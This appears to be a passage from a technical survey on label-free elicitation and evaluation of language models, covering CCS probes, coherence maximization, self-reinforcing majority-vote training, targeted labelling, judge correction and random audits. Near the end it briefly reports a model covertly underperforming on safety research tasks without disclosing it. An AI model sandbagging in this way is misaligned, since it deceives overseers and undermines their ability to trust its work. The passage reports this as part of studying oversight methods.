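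In experiments, the probes often found whatever feature was most prominent. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have represented her beliefs, because checking whether her word matched the final one would give the same result.

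In a third experiment, the prompt used examples to imply Alice's opinion on an item instead of stating it. The examples showed her classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

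Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if future methods add more consistency rules. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so a consistency rule won't identify the true one. Burns had suggested that there might be few such candidates, which people could list and examine, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many.

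The choice of prompt also remains a problem. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla-70B to interpret questions literally made the probes more accurate, but without labels there is no principled reason to prefer that wording. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to reduce the influence of distracting features by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately.

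### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to meet the objection by asking for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole dataset and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The score of a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

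where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability.

For example, suppose the dataset contains the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. Consistency requires exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true. Mutual predictability favours labelling the first two claims true, because both fit the concept of harmlessness that the model has learned. Without the contradiction count, giving every example the same label could score well, because identical labels are easy to predict.

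Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others. The search can also return to an example that already has a label.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent combinations and use the one with the highest score.
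4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T).

T is a temperature for the search, unrelated to the one for sampling answers, and it falls over time. When T is at its starting value of 10, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept, but when T is 1, the chance is 14%. This lets the search escape bad labels early on and makes it more selective later.

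Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of CCS and of models fine-tuned on other labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
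| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

The last row is the most relevant to oversight. Human annotators got only 60% of these questions right, so the method drew out an ability they could not have taught. Researchers could still score the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

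ICM's mistakes were not random. When the researchers randomly corrupted the correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, the models did worse with them than with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably follow that understanding too, and checking whether the labels are consistent with each other would not expose them.

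The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during training, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Scored by another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, the assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for maths and code. In a direct test, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM.

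ICM fails when the desired concept isn't prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels could still have been consistent and predictable, but they would have reflected some other idea of a good poem.

### Simpler methods and larger datasets

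Simpler methods can achieve much of ICM's gain without its search. In a 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took the gap between a model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with correctly labelled ones, and measured how much of it simpler methods could close. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels carry no information about the answers, but the examples show the model what kind of task it has to do.

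Bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, worked better. When the researchers also corrected contradictions after each round, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning with this method closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models.

These results came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, but the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, and that elicitation alone can't do this. Creating one fixed set of labels prevented the collapse, but most of the methods tested still gained nothing from the extra data.

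The follow-up also weakens some of the original evidence. On TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. For example, one question is about the largest European city that isn't the seat of a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires the same label for all three, so if the model recognises one as false, the others must be labelled false too. The 90.9% in the table is therefore not fully label-free.

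Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on two datasets with the published code. When they used ICM to compare assistant responses, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but finding it requires knowing the correct answers.

### Coherence as regularization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

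χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | question n, answers to the earlier questions)

The coherence of a set is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. A set with a coherence of −500 takes about 500 bits to describe. ICM has a closely related objective but predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

Their example shows how choosing the most coherent set of answers differs from answering each question separately. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. On burgers, 35% use mustard and 35% use something else. On fries, 35% use ketchup and 35% use something else, and all four combinations are equally common. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But for a random person, mustard and ketchup would each be right 35%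 of the time, and mayonnaise only 30%. So the most coherent set doesn't always have the most correct answers on average.

The main argument treats coherence as regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions that prevents a learner from fitting a few labelled examples too closely. Given N randomly chosen labelled questions, Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the difference between a set's accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all questions is at most

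√( (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

This guarantee can be very loose. For example, if 1,000 questions have answers that need half a bit each, then χ = −500. With 1,000 labelled draws and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies could differ by up to 71 percentage points. Lowering that limit to ten points would take about 50,000 draws, far more than there are questions. Without labels, the formula gives no guarantee.

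Without new labels, the theory relies on information that the pretrained model carries from its training data. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence under such a model can be equivalent to fitting labels with regularization, but they give a heuristic argument, not a proof. Their definition requires that the order of the questions not matter. This holds for exact Bayesian inference but only approximately for language models, and nobody has established how large the error is. Under a further theorem, the best prior is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers. The theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in very unlucky cases, and the researchers say it doesn't prove that coherence is better than other regularizers in practice.

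According to the theory, the true answers must be more coherent, under the model, than a typical set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise the method may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Checking this condition requires the true answers, and meeting it doesn't remove every error. If a model gives a misconception a probability of 60% and no other question bears on it, the most coherent set of answers includes the misconception.

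The experimental results are mixed. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds of resampling its answers to make them more coherent. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average, but again, knowing when to stop required labels. In another test, a small model gave higher probabilities to deliberately deceptive maths solutions than to honest ones, while a measure of how well solutions to related problems fit together favoured the honest ones. GPT-5 had written the deceptive solutions on request, so the result may not apply to deception that arises in other ways.

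Coherence can also improve without any gain in accuracy. Qiu and colleagues resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 science questions and four emotional ones for 2,048 rounds. The science answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until one described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

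### When agreement becomes the reward

A majority vote can be used to train a model as well as to select its answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this through test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards sampled answers that match the majority. On AIME 2024, the method raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 211%. The trained models also consistently beat the majority-vote accuracy of the original ones, so they did more than learn to reproduce the original votes.

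The risk is that training changes the model whose answers determine the reward. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on correct labels, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority answers, performance rose and then fell, as in Rahman and colleagues' study. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the fall, so each round trained the model on worse labels. Removing the wrong answers stabilised training, but this requires knowing the correct ones.

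He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. They attribute this to the rewards sharpening the model's initial preferences, which helps when the preferred answers are mostly right and hurts when they are mostly wrong. The timing of the collapse depended more on the initial model than on engineering choices.

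A simple case shows the sharpening. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers a question with two answers and three samples per vote. If the model gives an answer probability p, the average push that training exerts on it is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is 0.048 at p = 0.6, so the answer becomes more likely, and −0.048 at p = 0.4, so it becomes less likely. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is correct. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, training on it would change nothing, because F is zero at p = 1.

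This explains why individual wrong answers grow stronger, but not why a model can end up giving the same answer to every question. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Peize Ding attributes this to parameters that affect many answers at once, such as a general preference for one number. With N problems, each problem's own preference gets only 1/N of the training signal, while a shared preference collects the signal from all of them. More problems therefore give the shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In the simplified model, collapse begins at about

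N = ln(1/d) / (λ² G)

problems, where d is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each answer, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. With d = 0.01, λ = 0.3 and a starting probability of 0.62 for each preferred answer, the threshold is about 100 problems. Halving λ raises it to about 400.

In a small Transformer, removing the shared preference prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted collapse. The theory identifies a plausible mechanism but does not yet give a usable safety limit. Keeping the dataset small also does not protect against wrong answers, because a wrong majority can grow stronger without a general collapse.

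Newer methods try to make majority votes more reliable. Yan, Liang and colleagues (*What If Consensus Lies?*, 2026) accept a majority answer only under strict conditions and also train the model away from answers that appear unreliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, November 2026) distinguish two sources of error. The majority may be wrong by chance because the model sampled too few answers, or it may be wrong however many answers the model samples. Their method reduces the harm from the first kind of error, and it matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 settings. They conclude that the second kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

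He et al. see more promise in rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence, especially for tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one. In their early tests, performance kept improving when they trained with self-verification, without the same collapse. This does not help with questions whose answers are also too hard to check.

### From questions with answers to questions without

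The usual argument for trusting these methods is that they work on questions with known answers, so they should also work on similar questions whose answers are unknown. But it is hard to decide which questions are similar enough. Suppose one probe tracks what is true and another tracks what experts believe. On 1,000 test questions that experts answer correctly, both probes score 100%. They differ only on questions that experts get wrong, which is where people most need the first probe. Adding more test questions that experts answer correctly would not help to choose between them.

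The blog task avoids part of this problem because its labels didn't come from the annotators' judgement. The results show that label-free training can surpass human raters. But the task doesn't test questions on which many people hold a false belief, and Shrivastava and colleagues say such beliefs are one reason their simple methods may fail on very capable models.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared prompting methods and probes, including CCS and bootstrapping, on data that differ from the usual benchmarks. They used Llama 3.1 models. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled questions, hoping these would transfer to harder ones.

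For these methods to work, truth has to remain the most prominent relevant feature. When the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

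The mix of true and false cases in the training examples matters too. Someone looking for malicious code may have thousands of harmless examples and almost no malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at detecting malicious commands. A probe trained only on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B. But imbalance didn't always do harm. On maths, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but it did worse when every solution was right.

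The questions also need answers that the model can find. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in their scores, and an equal split between maths and politics would be 50%. Their scores for the value judgements were therefore almost as extreme as their scores for the maths.

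Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy questions to label-free training, helped only in some cases. These tests used fairly small models that answered without reasoning, and some of the datasets were artificial, so the size of the failures may not carry over to current systems. The tests still show that a method that succeeds on a standard benchmark can fail on new data without any visible change in its consistency or confidence.

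The training pressure on a signal also has to be similar in validation and in use, because agreement can become less reliable once training rewards it. Finally, the model has to put similar effort into questions with checkable answers and those without. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Agreement among the model's outputs may not reveal this if every attempt is weaker in the same way.

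## What a small number of labels adds

A few dozen well-chosen labels can show which of two configurations is more accurate when the outputs alone cannot. Under exact-match scoring, only the items on which the two disagree can affect the comparison, so only those need labels.

### Labelling the disagreements

Suppose two prompts give different answers to 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the better prompt is right on 65 of the 100. The other prompt is right on the remaining 35, so the difference in accuracy is 3 points. Someone who labels 40 of the 100 will find, on average, 26 that favour the better prompt and 14 that favour the other. If the 100 represent a much larger set of similar disagreements, the better prompt will be right on more than half of the 40 about 96% of the time. If only these 1,000 questions matter, that rises to about 99%, because the 40 labels then cover a large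 part of the disagreements.

Labelling 40 of the 1,000 questions at random works much less well. The prompts will disagree on only about four of them, and the other 36 labels can't show which prompt is better. The better prompt comes out ahead about 63% of the time, ties 17% of the time and falls behind the rest of the time. Getting 40 useful labels this way would take about 400 in total. Random labelling may also explain why Sorensen and colleagues found that selecting templates by accuracy on very few labelled items gave worse results than selecting them by mutual information.

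The saving is smaller when questions have more than two possible answers, because both prompts can be wrong on an item where they differ, and labelling that item doesn't help to choose between them. The saving also depends on the measure, since labels for the disagreements may not be enough to show which classifier has the higher F1.

With many candidates, each pair disagrees on different items, so someone has to decide which disagreements matter most. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), which compares models on questions that arrive one at a time, includes a simple baseline that labels at random, but only questions where the models' answers differ substantially. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) present a method for classifiers that updates its estimate of which one is best after each label and uses that estimate to pick the next item. They report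 that it cut the labels needed to find the best classifier by upwards of 70% compared with the previous best method.

### Select-LLM

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend this idea to free text. Their method, Select-LLM, gives each model a probability of being the best, starting with equal probabilities. It then labels the item q with the lowest value of

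Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q))

where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best, fⱼ(q) is its output, and s measures how similar two texts are. The sum is the expected similarity between the outputs of two models drawn at random according to those probabilities. It is low when the leading models give different outputs.

After a person writes the reference answer r, the method multiplies each model's probability by exp(s(r, fⱼ(q))/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The constant τ controls how much each label counts. The researchers set it without labels, in a trial run that scores each output by its average similarity to all the models' outputs.

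For example, suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and s is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. On one item, A and B agree and C differs, so the sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. On another, B and C agree and A differs, so the sum is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Select-LLM labels the second item because the two most probable models, A and B, disagree on it. If the label matches A's answer and τ is 1, the probabilities become 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. At the start, when all three probabilities were equal, the two items would have tied.

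The researchers tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with existing outputs from 156 models. Some of the datasets are the same benchmark with a different prompt or metric. For each dataset, they drew between 200 and 1,000 items and ran the selection, repeating this 1,000 times. On every dataset, Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian–English translation to 81.8% on a summarisation task scored by overlap in wording.

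On 17 of the datasets, the strongest competitor to Select-LLM was a method that labels the items on which the models agree least. It beat Select-LLM at first on six datasets, but for no more than the first 16% of the labelling budget. Durmazkeser and colleagues point out that Select-LLM also begins with low-agreement items, so its early choices depend on whether the best model does well on them. Someone who can get only a handful of labels may gain little from Select-LLM's more complex rule.

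Stopping early can also mean choosing a much worse model. On grade-school maths, when Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of trials, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best in the worst 5% of trials. For the other methods at the same budget, this gap was between 2.0% and 2.6%. Select-LLM's gap had fallen to 2.2% by the time it found the best model in 80% of trials.

All these methods depend on correct labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) traces one failure of targeted labelling to wrong labels in a set of film reviews. Of the 45 items where the tested model gave the labelled answer the lowest probability, 75% were mislabelled. Items on which good models disagree may likewise be ambiguous or mislabelled more often than others, so it is worth labelling them more carefully.

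### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Labelling only the questions on which two prompts disagree shows which prompt is more accurate, but little about how accurate it is. In the example above, the prompts agree on 900 questions and could be right on all of them or none, so the better prompt's accuracy could be anywhere from 6.5% to 96.5%.

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is average confidence, the mean probability that the model gives to its chosen answers. If the model is overconfident on the new items, the estimate is too high by the same amount.

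Garg and colleagues proposed thresholded confidence, which uses labelled items from an earlier dataset to correct for the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model had a mean confidence of 0.90 on those items but was right on only 80% of them. The method sets a threshold that 80% of the model's confidence scores exceed, say 0.84. If 70% of its answers on new items have a confidence above 0.84, its estimated accuracy on them is 70%. In tests mostly on image classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

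The correction fails when the relationship between confidence and accuracy changes. If a new template raises the same model's confidence without changing its answers, the share above 0.84 might rise to 92% while accuracy stays at 80%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found such shifts in the probabilities models gave to fixed answers. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of 20 settings in one prompt context, but above accuracy in all 20 when the answer followed the word "Guess:". Thresholded confidence is therefore risky for comparing templates, even on a single model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns of the same problem when a detector's surroundings change.

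You can't always tell from the new inputs which correction to make. Garg and colleagues prove this with an example that can be adapted to film reviews. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive whenever it contains the word "great". In the labelled set, half the reviews are positive, and the word appears in 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the new set, the word appears in 84% of reviews.

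One explanation is that 90% of the new reviews are positive and people use the word as before, in which case the classifier's accuracy is 88%. Another is that reviews with the word and reviews without it are each as likely to be positive as before, in which case its accuracy is 77%. If the classifier's confidence was calibrated on the labelled set, average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 77% in both cases. A few labels from the new set would help distinguish the two explanations.

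Confidence thresholds chosen on some tasks can give useless estimates on others. Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*, tested five models with up to seven billion parameters on 13 text-generation tasks. Estimates based on confidence thresholds from other tasks were wrong by about 40 points on average. Scoring 32 labelled examples from the task itself was wrong by about 5 points, and scoring eight by about 8. Their method learns from other labelled tasks how confidence relates to performance, and its best version was also wrong by about 5 points. But assuming that a model would match its average on other tasks was wrong by only 6.7 points, so confidence added little.

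### Combining labels with unlabelled outputs

A small labelled sample can also correct a cheap measure that covers many more items. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse the best-known way to do this, called prediction-powered inference. A judge marks a large number of outputs, people mark a small random sample of the same kind, and the estimate is

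judge's average on the large set + average of (people's mark − judge's mark) on the small set

Suppose a judge approves 78% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 100, it approves 80 and people approve 72, so it is too lenient by 8 points, and the estimated share that people would approve is 78 − 8 = 70%. If the judge and people differ on 12 of the 100, the standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.5 for the people's marks alone. The sample must be random, because labelling only disagreements would measure the judge's leniency on unusual items and apply it to ordinary ones.

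The method can also compare two fixed candidates if it corrects the difference between their scores. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses it this way to decide whether a change to a model's confidence scores is an improvement.

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use several classifiers' probabilities in place of a judge. They assume that items with the same correct answer share a characteristic pattern of probabilities across the classifiers. Their method estimates the unlabelled items' correct answers, fits a pattern for each answer, and repeats both steps, much like Dawid and Skene's procedure. The labelled items keep their known answers throughout, which helps to prevent a solution in which every answer is swapped.

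With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, the average error of the estimates was 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone. Reducing the error that much with random labels alone would ordinarily take about 26 times as many labels. The result depends on the patterns matching the correct answers. If all the classifiers are confidently wrong on some items, those items look like members of another class, and a set of 20 labelled items may include none of them.

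Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, place limits on how often the judge can be wrong. If a fraction θ of outputs are failures, and the judge flags a fraction T of the failures and a fraction F of the good outputs, then it flags a total of

F + (T − F)θ

If the judge flags 13.5% of outputs and T is 0.9, the failure rate is 10% when F is 0.05 but only 6.7% when F is 0.08. A small number of labels isn't enough to tell whether F is 0.05 or 0.08.

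The researchers use the labels to set a range for each rate. If the judge caught eight of ten labelled failures, for example, the range for T runs from about 0.60 to 0.88. The method then chooses the values of θ, T and F that best fit both the labels and the judge's marks, while keeping each rate within its range. The ranges are 75% intervals, so roughly one in four won't contain the true rate, which can bias the estimate.

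In exchange, the estimates vary less. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with methods such as prediction-powered inference, roughly the same improvement as having 10% more labels. The reduction reached about 30% in a version that sets separate ranges according to how sure the judge is about an output. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If fixed limits are wrong, the bias remains however much data is collected, so the advantage eventually disappears. The theory covers only fixed limits, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

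### How much a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any unbiased correction can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. However many outputs the judge marks, the labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. If the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers, and at least half the time, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed.

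Such a judge is of limited use. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the judge makes 20 mistakes in marking them. Even if the judge flags every wrong answer, it must also flag 20 right ones, so half its flags are false. With this judge, 100 labels are at most as useful as 160 labels without it. If the judge instead marks 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly, 100 labels are about as useful as 136 without it.

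A judge's scores need correcting because even a fairly accurate judge can rank models wrongly. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and every candidate is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra right answers contradicts the judge and is marked wrong, so the judge ranks the candidates in the reverse of their true order.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when the best judges of the time graded a much weaker model, Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little, and the factor then also slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

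The theorem has several conditions:

- Each output is either right or wrong. For judges that give probabilities, the researchers prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference.
- The labelled items are a random sample. Dividing the items into groups first can help somewhat, but in their tests it rarely more than halved the labels needed for the most capable models.
- Judging is no easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four, so tasks with answers that are easy to check can allow much larger savings.

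The limit applies to estimates of a single model's score. It does not rule out the tenfold saving in the two-prompt example, where the labels were used on cases where the prompts disagreed and the aim was to find the better prompt. It also does not apply to Shen and colleagues' method, which accepts some bias, or to Shanmugam and colleagues' method, which relies on assumptions about the pattern of probabilities.

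### Sending disagreements to a stronger model

Disagreement can also help to decide which questions a cheap model should pass on to a stronger one. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, start from the gain in accuracy that passing on a question would bring, which is the chance that the strong model is right minus the chance that the weak model's answer is right. They estimate it without labels as

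P(strong model differs from the weak answer) − P(two strong answers differ)

Suppose the strong model answers 18 on 90% of attempts and 26 on the rest, and the weak model answers 26. The two models disagree with probability 0.90, and two attempts by the strong model disagree with probability 0.18, so the score is 0.72 and the question is worth passing on. If the strong model instead spreads its answers evenly over five numbers, none of them the weak model's, the score is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20. The models always disagree in this case, but the strong model is probably guessing.

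The formula treats the strong model's answer distribution as the true chance that each answer is right. To avoid running the strong model on every question, the researchers collect answers from both models in advance and train small predictors of the two probabilities. The table gives accuracy when the weak model answers each question once and passes 20% of them to the strong model.

| Basis for choosing questions | MATH-500 | Spider (database queries) | AceCode (programming) |
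|---|---|---|---|
| None passed on | 38.0% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Weak model's token entropy | 46.8% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| Predictor of weak model's errors, trained on labels | 46.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Disagreement alone | 46.4% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| Disagreement minus strong model's own | 51.3% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| True gain, using labels | 57.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |

The full score beat the predictor trained on labels because knowing that the weak model is wrong doesn't show whether the strong model will do better. Subtracting the strong model's own disagreement helped a lot on maths but made little difference on the other two tasks. When the weak model answered each maths question eight times and passed half of the questions to the strong model, the weak model's self-consistency worked slightly better than the full score (69.4% against 68.6%).

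The predictors may also need retraining when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that predictors trained on labels learned which kinds of question were easy in their training data, and that this did not carry over to other data. Noorani and colleagues' predictors learn from model outputs instead of labels, but they could have the same weakness.

If both models give the same wrong answer, the score is low, just as it is when both are right. Sending the question to the strong model would not help, because it would only repeat the mistake, but a person could correct it. If a system sends people only the questions on which its models disagree, they never see the errors that all the models share.

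### Auditing the agreements

A random audit covers this gap. Someone draws items at random from those on which the models agree, finds the right answers, and counts the errors. Suppose the person comparing the two prompts labels 60 of the 900 agreed questions as well as 40 of the 100 disagreements. If three of the 60 agreed answers are wrong, the estimated accuracy on agreed questions is 95%. If the 40 other labels favour the better prompt by 26 to 14, its estimated accuracy is

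(900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.65) / 1,000 = 92%

and the other prompt's is 89%. The uncertainty in the audit is large. A 95% interval for the error rate on agreed questions runs from about 1% to 14%, so the better prompt's accuracy could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. The 3-point difference between the prompts is less uncertain, by about 2 points either way, because errors on agreed questions affect both prompts equally.

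If 60 audited items contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 4.9% at the 95% confidence level, or about 44 wrong answers among the 900. An audit of this size is much better at detecting a high error rate. If 9% of the agreed answers were wrong, as in Kohli's unanimous panel, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors only about once in 300 audits.

The sample has to be random because the errors that matter here look like right answers. An auditor who checks only suspicious items would miss them and couldn't use the result to estimate the error rate among the rest. The audit measures errors but leaves most of them in place, because 60 labels cover only one in 15 of the agreed questions. If the errors found have something in common, such as a topic or a type of calculation, the auditor can label similar items next.

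An audit can't be more accurate than its labels. On hard questions, finding each right answer may take an expert several days or require an experiment, which is feasible for a sample of 60 but not for all 900.
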